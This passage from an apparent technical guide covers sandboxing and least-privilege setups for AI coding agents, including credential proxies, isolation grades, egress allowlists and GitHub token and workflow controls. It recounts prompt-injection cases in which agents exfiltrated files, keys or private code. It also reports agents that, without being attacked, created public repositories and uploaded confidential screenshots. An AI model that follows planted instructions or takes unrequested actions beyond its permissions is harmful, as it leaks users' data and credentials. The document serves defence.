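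With a custom tool, the agent calls the tool to upload a branch instead of contacting GitHub itself. A program outside the sandbox then opens its own encrypted connection to GitHub, using a token that the agent never sees. This avoids having to decrypt the agent's traffic, and the tool can be limited to the operations the job requires, but someone has to write or check a tool for every service.

A decrypting proxy sits between the agent and a service such as GitHub. The shop installs the proxy's certificate in the agent's environment so that programs there trust the proxy as if it were the service. The proxy decrypts each request, adds the token, encrypts the request again and sends it on. This works with any web service and lets the agent use ordinary commands, but the shop has to manage the certificates. Some programs also ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly, so the network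 has to redirect or block those connections. The proxy becomes a valuable target for attackers because it holds the keys and can read everything that passes through it.

The model provider's key is easier to handle. Claude Code can be set to send its model requests to an address the team chooses. A proxy there can receive them unencrypted, add the key and forward them over HTTPS.

A proxy also has to reject credentials that it didn't supply. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Claude Cowork, whose proxy allowed traffic to Anthropic's service because the product can't work without it. In the reported attack, a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination.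 Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts requests to its service only if they carry the session's own token. According to the company, the standard isolation software worked as intended, and the failure was in a component it had built itself.

### An administrator's key behind the proxy

Suppose the shop gives its proxy a token belonging to an administrator of its whole GitHub organisation, the shared account that owns all its repositories. The invoicing agent never receives the token, and a search of its environment finds no secrets. The agent then follows a malicious error message and sends GitHub a request to delete the payment team's repository. GitHub is on the proxy's list, so the proxy adds the token and GitHub deletes the repository.

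The proxy hides the key but leaves the agent's effective authority unchanged. The agent could delete the repository if it read the token from an environment variable, and it can still do so by sending the request through the proxy. The proxy is therefore a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

The proxy may not even prevent the agent from obtaining a key that works elsewhere. An administrator can usually create new credentials, and some services return them in the reply to an ordinary request. The proxy would pass that reply to the agent, which could copy the new key into a pull request. An intruder who found the key there could keep using it after the shop stopped the agent.

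Keys with broad access are common. Among the credentials whose scope Hush could classify, 53 per cent covered a whole organisation, account, workspace or database. Of those with a known expiry policy, 80 per cent did not expire by default. These figures describe keys that developers had left in public files, so they may overstate the problem in more careful teams. Even so, moving existing keys behind a proxy does not narrow their scope.

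The shop can fix this by replacing the administrator's token with one that covers only the invoicing repository, which GitHub's newer token types allow. It can also set the proxy to allow only specific operations, such as opening a pull request in that repository. The proxy has to read the requests to do this, so this option also needs a custom tool or decryption. The narrow token is more dependable because GitHub enforces it even if the proxy has a fault.

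| Where the shop keeps the GitHub token | What an outsider could obtain | What a hijacked agent could do while running |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator's token in an environment variable | The token, usable until it expires or someone revokes it | Anything the administrator can do |
| The same token, limited to one hour | The token for up to an hour, and any longer-lasting key created with it | Anything the administrator can do |
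| Administrator's token behind a proxy | Not the token, but possibly a new key created with it | Anything the administrator can do that the proxy lets through |
| Token for the invoicing repository behind a proxy | Not the token | Read and change that repository, within the token's permissions |

Even the last arrangement doesn't protect the build pipeline's key for publishing containers. If the tests that a hijacked agent uploads can read that key, they can send it out without going through the proxy.

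## The host machine: files, processes and network

A credential proxy keeps keys away from an agent only if the agent can't find others on the machine where it runs. On a developer's laptop, the agent usually can find others, because its harness runs under the developer's login. That login also lets the agent open her other projects and downloads, stop her other programs and connect to anything the laptop can reach, including the internet, the office network and any test database on the laptop itself.

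Every command the agent runs inherits this access, as does every program that command starts. *Claude Code sandbox* (Reehals, 2026) describes a demonstration that Mozilla's 0DIN security team published in June 2026. In it, an ordinary-looking repository uses a Python package that fails on first use with an instruction to run a set-up command. That command looks up a text record in the internet's address system, decodes it and runs the result, which gives the attacker remote control under the developer's login. A reviewer would find nothing malicious in the repository, because the harmful code arrives only when the command runs. 0DIN found Cursor, Copilot and Gemini CLI vulnerable to versions of the trick. An approval prompt would have shown only a routine set-up step.

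### What the defaults allow

Many coding agents now come with a sandbox that the operating system enforces, so its limits hold whatever commands the model issues. The defaults vary a good deal. The table compares Claude Code, Codex and the agent built into the Cursor code editor, using the 2026 versions of Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Cursor's *Run Modes*.

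| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on from the start | No, the user turns it on | Yes | Yes for shell commands, in the recommended mode |
| What sandboxed commands can read | Nearly the whole computer, including the usual folders for SSH and Amazon keys | No default limit documented; users add rules to protect secrets | Files outside the project, without asking |
| Where they can write | The working folder | The working folder and temporary folders | The working folder and temporary folders |
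| Network | No domains until the user allows them | Off | Nearly 100 domains, including github.com |
| When the sandbox blocks a command | The agent can ask the user to let it run outside | The agent can ask the user to let it run outside | The agent can retry outside, after a second model reviews the command |

Some of these defaults depend on the circumstances. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, perhaps because a Linux package is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. A team can change a setting to prevent Claude Code from starting in that case. Codex recommends read-only access when the folder has no version control, because the user would have no history to restore after a bad edit.

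None of the three vendors documents a default that limits reading to the project. The operating system controls reading and writing separately, so the write limit stops a hijacked agent from damaging the developer's other projects but doesn't stop it from reading her SSH key and sending it to a stranger. Vendors have a practical reason to leave reading open, because compilers and test tools use libraries and certificates from all over the machine. In October 2026, Cursor added a narrower mode that lets sandboxed commands read only the project, the folders the user has listed and the system files that common tools need.

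Closing the gap in Claude Code takes two sets of rules. Its sandbox covers shell commands, but the built-in file-reading tool, tool servers and hooks (commands the harness runs automatically at set moments) all run outside it. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, written for an open-source project, therefore blocks the key folders in both the sandbox settings and the permission rules for the reading tool. It also blocks commands such as `curl`, which fetches web pages, but treats those rules as advisory because a Python script can make the same request without calling `curl`.

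The sandbox rules can also conflict. Reehals blocks the home folder, allows the project folder again, and then denies access to the project's `.env` file so that its secrets don't become readable with the rest of the folder. But according to a 2026 guide from the University of Vermont, an allow rule for reading overrides a deny rule in Claude Code. If that applies here, the `.env` file stays readable. The team can check by asking the agent to print a dummy `.env` file with a shell command.

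Codex's permission profiles, described in OpenAI's *Permissions* and still in beta in mid-2026, have a clearer order of precedence. A rule for a more specific path overrides a rule for a broader one, and if two rules are equally specific, the denial takes precedence. A profile can let commands read basic system files and write to the project, but stop them from opening any `.env` file anywhere in it.

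### Four grades of isolation

How well a sandbox isolates a program depends on what it shares with the host, the machine it runs on. The most important shared part is usually the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs open files, start other programs and use the network through system calls, which are requests to the kernel. A flaw in a shared kernel can let a program escape its sandbox.

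An operating-system sandbox runs the program on the host and has the kernel restrict what it can reach. On Linux, a tool called bubblewrap shows the program only the listed folders, so a key file outside them appears not to exist. On macOS, Apple's Seatbelt rejects forbidden system calls, and the program gets an error. *Sandbox internals*, a design document for a sandbox around Claude Code, accepts that the agent can still see the host's running programs and the commands that started them. It classes this as a disclosure of information rather than credentials, which is correct unless one of those commands contains a password.

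A container gives the program its own view of files, processes and network but shares the host's kernel. How well it isolates the program depends on how the team sets it up. Anthropic's example container has no network, no administrator rights, a read-only system disk and at most 100 processes. Docker, the most common container software, blocks about 44 system calls by default, and a team can block more.

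gVisor puts another layer between the container and the kernel. It intercepts the program's system calls and handles most of them itself, so malicious code would have to break gVisor before it could attack the host's kernel. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that its chat product runs. The extra layer costs nothing for pure calculation, makes simple system calls about twice as slow, and in the worst cases slows work that constantly opens and closes files by 10 to 200 times. Builds can come uncomfortably close to that pattern, because installing libraries means handling thousands of small files.

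A virtual machine has its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor divides the physical hardware between virtual machines, and an attacker who takes over the kernel inside one still has to break the hypervisor to reach the host. Firecracker, a hypervisor for small virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory. Those figures don't include copying the code or installing the tools. Anthropic doesn't consider virtual machines automatically safer than gVisor, because much depends on the quality of the hypervisor and of the software that imitates disks and network cards.

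| Grade | Shared with the host | Cost | Still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Kernel, installed programs, all files that the rules leave open | Very low | Readable host files; the host, through a kernel flaw |
| Container | Kernel, mounted folders | Low | Mounted folders; the host, through a kernel flaw |
| gVisor | Kernel, behind gVisor's layer; mounted folders | From none to 10–200 times slower, depending on file use | Mounted folders; the host, through flaws in gVisor and then the kernel |
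| Virtual machine | Hardware, hypervisor, mounted folders | A full start-up, though under 125 ms with Firecracker | Mounted folders; the host, through a hypervisor flaw |

A mounted folder is one that the host makes available inside the sandbox. In all four grades, any data the agent can send over the network connections the team allows also remains exposed.

Moving to a stronger grade therefore helps against some attacks and not others. It helps if the invoicing agent downloads a library that attacks the kernel, but not if the agent follows an instruction in an error message to copy a mounted file into a web request, because that attack uses only access the team has granted. Much can still pass through a strong boundary. The virtual machine described in Docker's *Isolation layers*, for example, forwards requests by default to the developer's SSH agent, a program that holds her private keys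 and signs with them on request. The keys stay on the host, but any program inside the virtual machine can request a signature and log in to a server as her.

A sandbox's coverage matters as much as its strength. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes Claude Code's shell sandbox as insufficient for unattended work because it leaves tool servers and hooks outside. It recommends running the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox. A Claude Code process outside the shell sandbox also decides whether to apply the sandbox's limits to each command, so a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can get a command run without them. Teams can prevent this with a setting that makes Claude Code ignore requests to leave the sandbox, although commands on its list of exceptions still run outside.

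Isolation also hides the agent from the company's security team. Customers asked Anthropic why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. The boundary that contained Claude also blocked the software. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't live monitoring.

### Choosing what to mount

The simplest way to limit file access is to mount only the working folder. The agent can still change or delete anything in that folder, so the team has to check what it contains. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another location, so one inside the folder can lead to the developer's keys outside it. The sandbox has to follow the link before checking whether the agent may open the destination. A hard link is harder to catch because it gives one file two equally valid names. Docker warns that if a project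 file is a hard link to a file elsewhere, an agent with write access to the project can change that other file too.

Some tools also need files from the home folder. *Sandbox internals* describes a sandbox that hides the whole folder, then restores selected parts. It restores almost nothing from the settings subfolder, where programs that follow the convention keep their credentials, but nearly everything from the subfolders for program data and downloads, so new tools work without a change to the rules. This approach relies on every tool keeping its credentials in the settings subfolder, and the document advises checking each new tool.

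A read-only mount lets the agent read files without changing them. This suits an agent that reviews code, but the invoicing agent has to edit files and run builds that create new ones. An overlay allows this without changing the originals by storing the agent's changes in a separate layer, which the developer can inspect, apply or discard. The team can also give the agent a writable folder in memory that disappears when the container stops.

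With a private clone, the agent edits its own copy of the repository and the developer fetches the changes when she wants them. Docker has an option that mounts her repository read-only and makes the clone inside the virtual machine, so the agent can't alter her copy even with full administrator rights in that machine. It can still read everything in her project folder, including an `.env` file that git ignores. A clone made directly from GitHub avoids this because it contains only what somebody has uploaded.

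Claude Cowork also has a mode that allows reading and writing but not deletion. This prevents a common accident, in which an agent deletes files that somebody needed while tidying up. If the agent can still overwrite files, it can still lose data, for example by replacing a month of invoices with a blank page. Backups protect against both deletion and overwriting.

### Files that run later

A sandbox limits a program while it runs, but a file that the program leaves behind may run later without those limits. Suppose a hijacked invoicing agent can write anywhere in the developer's project folder. It creates a git hook, a script that git runs automatically at certain times, such as just before a commit. After the sandbox closes, the developer commits a change, and git runs the script under her login with access to all her files.

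She would probably not notice the script, because Git keeps hooks in a hidden folder called `.git` and the command that lists changes to the project doesn't include them. Shell profiles carry a similar risk, because a command added to one runs whenever she opens a new terminal. A code editor may run tasks from a project's settings when it opens the folder, and build files run whenever somebody builds the program. An agent that can write to its own settings can add a hook or a new tool server that runs outside the sandbox at the next launch.

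Vendors protect some of these files even inside folders where the agent can write. Codex makes `.git` and its own settings folders read-only, and Cursor protects git's hooks and the editor's settings. Anthropic's sandbox for the whole Claude Code process blocks writes to hooks and shell profiles in the project's main folder. On Linux, however, it lists the protected files only at launch, so if the agent later downloads a second repository into the project, the hooks there are unprotected.

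No such list can cover everything, because the agent has to edit some files that run later. The invoicing agent can hardly repair builds without changing build files. Docker advises treating whatever the agent has touched like a pull request from an untrusted contributor and reviewing it before running it. A private clone makes this easier by keeping the changes off the developer's machine until she fetches them.

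#### Settings that ran before consent

A repository can also contain its own settings for a coding agent. This lets a team share the same rules, but it means that a stranger's repository may contain a hook. Claude Code therefore asks whether the user trusts a folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws to Anthropic that let code run before the user had agreed. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup and ran the hook before asking. A developer could trigger this just by downloading someone's repository and opening it in Claude Code to review a pull request.

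Anthropic fixed the flaws by changing the software to wait for the user's answer before reading or running the project's settings. It advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet, even if it feels local. The flaws are also a reason to start the whole harness inside the sandbox, so that a hook that runs too early can reach only what the sandbox allows.

### Controlling egress

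Egress is network traffic that leaves the agent's environment, and limiting it can stop stolen data from getting out. The usual method is an allowlist of domains, which a proxy outside the sandbox enforces. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes such a policy for the company's own use of Codex. The policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires a person to approve unfamiliar ones.

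The built-in proxies in Claude Code and Anthropic's separate sandbox check the domain name a program gives when it opens a connection, but they don't decrypt the traffic that follows. On some large hosting networks, a program can therefore name a permitted site and then reach a different one through the encrypted connection, a technique called domain fronting. A decrypting proxy can detect the mismatch.

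A separate rule should cover private addresses, which lead to other machines on the office network, and loopback addresses, which lead back to the host. Services at these addresses often accept requests from any caller. The rule should also cover link-local addresses, because cloud machines commonly use one to provide credentials. Docker's *Default security posture* lists all three kinds as blocked. Codex blocks them once the user has turned on both network access and its network proxy. If network access is on but the proxy is off, commands can connect anywhere.

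Blocking domains by name isn't enough to keep an agent away from private addresses, because an attacker can register an innocent-looking domain and point it at one. Codex looks up the address first and blocks the request if the result is private. But the attacker can give a public address for the check and a private one for the connection a moment later. OpenAI says its check reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, and recommends a lower-level network block where attackers may control the address records. *Sandbox internals* uses such a block. It removes the network routes to private address ranges, restores only the necessary exceptions, and doesn't start the agent if the block is missing.

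#### An allowed domain grants all its functions

Even a perfect domain check would not have stopped the Claude Cowork attack described under secrets, because the stolen files went to Anthropic's own service, which was on the allowlist. Anthropic had allowed the service so that Claude could receive the model's replies, but this also allowed uploads to anyone's account. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a set of places that Claude could safely contact. It now considers an allowlist a "capability grant", because the agent can use every function that a listed domain offers.

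Anthropic's proxy, which now checks for the session's token, runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make those servers fetch something from the web on the agent's behalf.

The same reasoning applies to GitHub, where allowing a narrower domain doesn't necessarily give an agent fewer functions. Reehals rightly warns that allowing github.com gives an attacker a way to send data out, because the site hosts so much material from so many users, and suggests allowing only api.github.com and a package registry. But programs use api.github.com to create repositories, comments and shared snippets of text, so an agent that finds an attacker's token in an error message can use it there to publish customer records. Apache Magpie makes a similar point about GitHub's command-line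 tool, which uses api.github.com by default, and relies on a person to confirm actions that change something.

The shop should therefore list what each destination lets the agent do, as well as why the agent needs it.

| Destination | What the job needs | What open access would add | Narrower route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Download the invoicing repository, upload a branch, open a pull request | Uploads to any account whose token the agent finds | A tool outside the sandbox that offers only these operations on this repository |
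| Package registry | Download libraries | Publishing a package with an attacker's key | An internal copy of the registry that accepts only downloads |
| Model provider | Send each step's text and receive the reply | File uploads to another customer's account | A proxy that accepts only model requests with the session's own token |
| Staging logs and cluster | Read one service's logs, restart its pods | Contact with other machines on the internal network | Two tools outside the sandbox, one for each operation |

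### The narrowest workable setting for the invoicing agent

The shop can run the invoicing agent in a small virtual machine instead of on a developer's laptop, starting one for each failed build and deleting it when the agent has finished. The whole harness runs inside the virtual machine, so the same limits apply to its file tools, hooks and shell commands. The virtual machine contains nothing from anyone's home folder and has no access to the host's Docker socket, which would give the agent control of the host.

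The virtual machine gets a fresh clone of the repository from GitHub. The agent can write to the clone and to a temporary folder, while the rest of the disk is read-only. The tests use an empty database inside the virtual machine. If the agent plants a git hook or changes a shell profile, deleting the virtual machine also deletes the file.

The virtual machine has no direct network connection. A proxy on the host carries its traffic over the four narrower routes in the table and rejects everything else, including traffic to private and link-local addresses. The shop turns off the option to run commands outside the sandbox. If the proxy or the sandbox fails to start, the job stops and a developer repairs the build herself.

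Having no network at all while the agent works would be stricter still. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex comes close to this by default. It installs libraries in a set-up phase with network access, then removes the secrets and disconnects the machine before the agent begins. That would suit many coding tasks, but fixing a broken build often requires a different version of a library, and the invoicing agent can't test one without downloading it. The internal registry lets the agent download it without internet access.

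If the shop has to use a laptop, the built-in sandbox can provide partial isolation. The shop would block reads outside the project except for system files, use a fresh clone without an `.env` file, and remove credentials from the environment variables. Everything would still share the laptop's kernel, and each tool server would need its own sandbox.

In the virtual machine, the earlier attack on the customer records would mostly fail. The internal registry might still deliver the attacker's broken library, and the agent might still act on the library's error message and look up the latest invoice errors, but it would have no connection to the attacker's server. It could put the customers' names in a pull request, where colleagues would see them, or write a test with a hidden instruction to send them out. The virtual machine would stop that test from sending the names, but the build pipeline,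 which runs the same test on another machine after the upload, might not.

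## GitHub repositories and workflows

The invoicing agent reaches GitHub through a tool that needs a token, and the token's permissions limit what the tool could do if it had a fault. The shop has to restrict both those permissions and what the agent's pushes can trigger in the build pipeline.

### Four kinds of token

Two of the four kinds of token are personal access tokens, which a user creates to use in place of a password. GitHub added the fine-grained type in 2022, and the older type is now called classic. A classic token can last forever, according to GitHub (2022). The third kind belongs to a GitHub App, a program that has its own identity on GitHub and that an administrator installs on chosen repositories. The fourth is `GITHUB_TOKEN`. GitHub Actions, the service that runs build pipelines on GitHub, creates a new one for each job, which is a series of steps that run on one machine.

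| Token | Repositories | Operations | Lifetime | Name on the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal token | All that its owner can reach | Broad scopes, such as `repo` for reading and writing | No limit unless the owner sets one; GitHub removes it after a year without use | The owner's |
| Fine-grained personal token | Chosen ones belonging to one user or organisation, plus read access to all public ones | A separate setting for each kind of resource | The owner chooses; the organisation can set a maximum | The owner's |
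| App installation token | Some or all of those where the app is installed | Some or all of the app's permissions | One hour | The app's |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | The one that contains the pipeline | Those in the repository's settings or the pipeline's own file | Until the job ends, and at most 6 hours on GitHub's machines or 24 on the team's own | The GitHub Actions app's |

GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* recommends fine-grained tokens wherever they work, but lists several gaps. A fine-grained token can't cover two organisations at once or contribute to a public project whose owner hasn't made the user a member. It also can't call the Checks API, which programs use to read and report build results. A developer who hits one of these gaps will probably create a classic token, which also gives access to everything else she can reach. An organisation can prevent this by blocking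 classic tokens from its repositories.

An installation token suits the invoicing agent better. A program outside the virtual machine holds the app's private key and uses it to request a token when a job starts. The request should name the invoicing repository and the permissions the job needs, because the defaults can give the agent far too much access. If the request leaves out the repositories, GitHub issues a token for every repository where the app is installed, and if it leaves out the permissions, the token carries all of the app's permissions.

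The invoicing agent needs permission to write to the repository's contents, to write pull requests and to read pipeline logs. GitHub offers a ready-made form for a fine-grained token that updates code and opens pull requests, but the form also includes permission to edit the pipeline's files. In its description of the form, GitHub advises removing that permission if the user doesn't need it, and this agent doesn't need it.

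The account an agent uses affects both how GitHub attributes its actions and who can approve its pull requests. If the agent uses a developer's personal token, GitHub attributes everything it does to her, and an investigator can't easily tell her work from the agent's. If the agent acts as a GitHub App, its actions appear under the app's name. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, but it treats the agent's pull requests as the app's, so the developer can approve a change she asked for unless another rule prevents this.

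### Two leaks through broad access

The assistant mentioned earlier had 16 writing tools for a task that needed two reading tools, which shows how much unneeded access a classic token can add. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* connects this example to a case that Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security firm Invariant Labs reported in May 2025. An issue in a public repository contained instructions for any agent that read it. A user's agent read the issue, opened the user's private repositories and published what it found.

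The user's task concerned one repository, but the token covered all of them. According to the paper, a fine-grained token with read-only access to that one repository would have prevented the leak. The injection would still have occurred, because the agent would still have read the stranger's issue, but the agent could not have read private code or published it. The paper concedes that such a token would soon be too restrictive, because the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access.

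Agents have also published private material without being attacked. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* reports a September 2026 finding by the research firm Glow Labs. Developers had asked agents to prove that a change to a screen worked. GitHub accepts image uploads for pull requests only through a browser, but coding agents work from the command line, so some looked for another place to put their screenshots.

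An agent at a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees created a public repository in the developer's personal account and uploaded screenshots of billing records to it. About a third of the affected organisations had developers using a tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable skill and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings within a week.

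Glow Labs found more than 13,000 images from over 300 organisations in more than 900 repositories. The count doesn't measure how often agents put screenshots in public repositories, because nobody knows how many sessions involved screenshots. Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code on a test project, where the agent reasoned that the images needed a host and created a public repository for them. Unrelated user errors are therefore an unlikely explanation for the exposed images.

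Employees had created 93 per cent of the repositories involved under their own usernames. A company's branch rules and reviews don't apply to those repositories, and its security team may never check them. An installation token for the invoicing repository would have prevented this, since it can't create a repository in a developer's account. The token only helps if the agent can't find the developer's own GitHub login, which is another reason to keep the agent off her laptop. Glow Labs recommends configuring agents so that they don't work unattended. The shop should also give the agent a private place for screenshots so that it doesn't need the workaround.

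### Branch rules, reviews and workflow files

Permission to write to a repository's contents covers all its branches, and no token setting can limit it to one. The shop therefore needs rules on the repository itself. Without them, the invoicing agent could push straight to the main branch, from which the shop builds its production containers, or merge its own pull request.

A branch rule on the main branch can block direct pushes, deletion and history rewrites, but the agent could still overwrite a colleague's unfinished work on another branch. The team can extend the rule to all branches except those whose names start with a chosen prefix, and let the agent write only to those.

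Required review prevents a merge until somebody else has approved the pull request. An agent with two identities can get around this by opening a pull request with an app's token and approving it with a developer's. Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025) point out in *Granite* that permission to write pull requests includes permission to approve them, and that a hijacked program could use this to approve an attacker's change. The team should give the agent only one identity and not count approvals from apps. It should also have GitHub cancel an approval when new changes arrive, because the agent could otherwise add code after the review.

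GitHub calls a pipeline a workflow and defines it in a file in the repository's `.github/workflows` folder. The file sets which events start the workflow, what commands it runs and which secrets it uses. An agent able to edit this file could add a command that sends every available secret to an outside address. GitHub therefore rejects an upload that changes a workflow file unless the token has a separate permission to change these files.

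Branch rules and reviews protect the main branch, and the workflow permission protects the file that defines the pipeline. Even when all three controls work perfectly, they leave open the route noted earlier, through the ordinary files that the pipeline runs from the agent's own branch.

### An agent that may only edit tests

Suppose the shop decides to be stricter. The agent may now change only the scripts that test the invoicing service, and only on its own branch. The upload tool rejects changes to any other file. On paper the agent has almost no authority, since test scripts never reach a customer. Suppose also that the shop's workflow has a single job, which runs the tests and, on the main branch, publishes the finished container. A hijacked agent could then proceed as follows:

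1. The agent adds a few lines to a test script and uploads its branch, as its permissions allow.
2. The upload starts the workflow. The agent hasn't touched the workflow file, so GitHub has no reason to object.
3. GitHub creates a token for the job and supplies the publishing key, which the workflow file lists among the job's settings.
4. The job runs the test script, which can read those settings and use the job's network connection.
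5. The script sends the key to an outsider, or uses it to publish a container of its own.

The agent can do all this without opening a pull request, so a reviewer may first see the script after the key has leaked. The team could move the key from the job's settings to the one step that publishes. That removes the easiest route to the key, but the job's other steps still run on the same machine. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) found that GitHub's software wrote all the secrets passed to a job into a temporary folder that the job's other steps could read. GitHub told the researchers that this was intentional but that it planned to restrict access.

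Attackers have also read secrets from memory. Moazen and colleagues describe how, in March 2025, an attacker took over `tj-actions/changed-files`, a ready-made step that lists the files in a change. The attacker pointed existing version labels at malicious code, which copied the memory of the program running the job and printed the credentials it contained to the logs. The attack affected an estimated 23,000 repositories. In 2026, malicious packages collected `GITHUB_TOKEN` from jobs that ran them and used its write access to save stolen secrets in the victims' repositories.

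The agent's effective authority on GitHub is therefore at least

*A* = *W* ∪ ⋃<sub>*j* ∈ *J*</sub> (*T*<sub>*j*</sub> ∪ *S*<sub>*j*</sub> ∪ *N*<sub>*j*</sub>)

where *W* is what the agent may write and *J* is the set of jobs that run a file in *W* without a person's approval. For each such job, *T* is what its token allows, *S* is what its secrets open and *N* is what its machine can reach over the network.

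Koishybayev and colleagues found that at least 30.9 per cent of the repositories they studied had a workflow that ran scripts from the repository's own code. A pipeline that tests a change has to run it, so this isn't a mistake.

#### How much the job's token allows

In the same study, Koishybayev and colleagues found that 99.8 per cent of 447,238 workflows were over-privileged, which is the best-known figure on workflow permissions. They checked which workflow files set their own permissions. Only about 900 did, and the rest received GitHub's default at the time, which allowed reading and writing. Of the roughly 900 that set permissions, only 62 per cent chose read-only access.

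The figure mostly measures how many teams had kept the default, so it doesn't show how many workflows had no use for write access. The sample also leaned towards workflows that needed it, because the researchers had selected repositories whose workflows changed the repository or used GitHub's APIs. The finding describes 2022, but it is still serious because any malicious code in a workflow with write access could have changed the repository.

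GitHub has since made the token read-only by default for new organisations outside an enterprise account and for new repositories in personal accounts (GitHub, 2023). Existing organisations and repositories kept their old setting, and a new repository in an organisation inherits the organisation's. If the shop set up its organisation in 2020 and never changed the setting, a repository it creates today still gives its workflows write access. GitHub (2023) noted that many workflows still had full write access they didn't need when it released a tool for finding the minimum permissions in June 2023.

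More recent studies suggest the problem remains common. Moazen and colleagues classed 46.3 per cent of 12,915 jobs from popular repositories as over-privileged. This figure can't be compared with the older 99.8 per cent to measure progress, because one counts jobs and the other whole workflows, and the samples differ. In *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows*, Abrokwah and Ghaleb (2025) examined projects in three programming languages and found that permissions were among the areas where workflows most often failed to follow good practice.

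The shop can set permissions in the workflow file instead of relying on the default. Once it names any permission, GitHub sets the ones it leaves out to none. Read access to the repository's contents is enough for a job that only downloads and builds the code (GitHub, 2021).

#### Separating the tests from the key

A read-only token doesn't protect the publishing key, so the shop can split the workflow into two jobs, which GitHub runs on separate machines. The first job runs the tests with no secrets. The second holds the key and runs only after a merge to the main branch. That job has to rebuild the container from the merged code, because a harmful test could have altered any files from the first job.

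| How the shop runs the tests | What a harmful test script could do |
|---|---|
| In one job with the publishing key and a write token | Publish a container, send out the key, change branches that no rule protects |
| In one job with the publishing key and a read-only token | Publish a container, send out the key and the source code |
| In a separate job with a read-only token and no secrets | Send out the source code, report false test results |
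| In that separate job, after a person has read the script and approved the run | The same, if the person misses the harmful lines |

In the third row, the script could still send out the source code, because a job on GitHub's machines can normally contact any site. If the shop runs jobs on its own machines, the script may also reach the office network, and anything the script leaves behind may affect the next job unless the shop resets the machine.

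GitHub gives strangers less access than this agent has. A stranger can propose a change by making a fork, a separate copy of the repository, and opening a pull request from it. When that pull request starts a workflow, GitHub reduces the token's write permissions to read-only unless an administrator has chosen otherwise, and by default it withholds the repository's secrets. The invoicing agent uploads to a branch of the shop's own repository, so its code runs with the same privileges as a colleague's. The shop could have the agent work from a fork instead, but it would then have to check for workflows that use the `pull_request_target` trigger, because those workflows can access the secrets even when a pull request comes from a fork.

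Moazen and colleagues propose limiting the permissions of each step within a job. Their system, Granite, works like a credential proxy, adding the real token only to requests that the step's policy allows. In tests on 42 over-privileged jobs, Granite removed write access from about 83 per cent of the steps that had held it, and steps took 7.9 per cent longer on average. But it runs only on a team's own machines and protects only `GITHUB_TOKEN`. The publishing key would remain exposed, so the shop would still need separate jobs.

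### The Copilot cloud agent

GitHub sells a coding agent of its own, the Copilot cloud agent, which works on a temporary machine and delivers its changes as a pull request. GitHub documents limits at each stage of a task:

1. A user with write access to the repository starts the agent, for example by assigning it an issue. The agent never receives comments from people without write access.
2. GitHub removes hidden characters and invisible comments from the text before passing it on.
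3. The agent works behind a firewall that restricts its internet access. It can upload to only one branch, either a new one for the task or that of an existing pull request on which somebody mentioned it.
4. Automatic checks look for security flaws, leaked secrets and dangerous libraries in the new code, and the agent tries to fix what they find.
5. The agent opens a draft pull request. It can't mark the draft as ready, approve it or merge it.
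6. Workflows don't run on the new code until a user with write access has reviewed it and clicked a button to approve the run.
7. Somebody other than the person who requested the change approves the pull request, if the repository requires approval, and a person merges it.

The sixth step addresses the test-script problem by taking the agent's uploads out of *J*, because the job runs the script only after somebody has had a chance to read it. The protection depends on that person looking for harmful code before the tests run, but most reviewers are used to waiting for the results first. According to GitHub, any user with write access can approve the run, including the developer who requested the change and wants it to pass. Teams can also turn this step off so that workflows start automatically, and the jobs then need the same separation as the shop's.

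The seventh step prevents the requester from approving the result, which closes the gap that an app's separate name creates. GitHub lists Copilot as the author of each commit (a saved set of changes) and the developer as co-author. It also signs the commits and links each one to the agent's session log, so an investigator can trace a strange line of code to the request that produced it.

Copilot can also run automatically on a schedule or after an event, such as a new issue. GitHub then attributes the work to whoever set up the automation, and that person can't approve it. By default, events from users without write access don't start these runs. That restriction wouldn't protect the invoicing agent from a library's misleading error message, which it would read even if a trusted colleague had started the run.

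### Staged writes in Agentic Workflows

Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that in April 2026 researchers used prompt injection to get GitHub agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub to disclose credentials. GitHub designed Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents inside GitHub Actions, on the assumption that such attacks will sometimes succeed. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that everything in an ordinary job shares one zone of trust, so a hijacked agent could read the secrets and interfere with other tools. Agentic Workflows therefore gives the agent no secrets and no direct write access.

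GitHub's *Security Architecture* sets out the stages:

1. A developer describes the task and its limits in a text file. A compiler turns this into a workflow and, in its strict mode, rejects the file if it gives the agent write permissions.
2. When an event starts the workflow, one stage checks the permissions of whoever caused it, and another cleans the incoming text, for example by removing links to unapproved sites.
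3. The agent runs in a container with read-only access to GitHub. Separate containers hold the credentials for its tools and its model, and a firewall allows only listed domains.
4. When the agent wants to open a pull request, the system saves the proposal in a file and changes nothing on GitHub.
5. After the agent has finished, fixed rules check the proposals. They can allow only certain operations, limit the number of pull requests and remove anything that looks like a secret.
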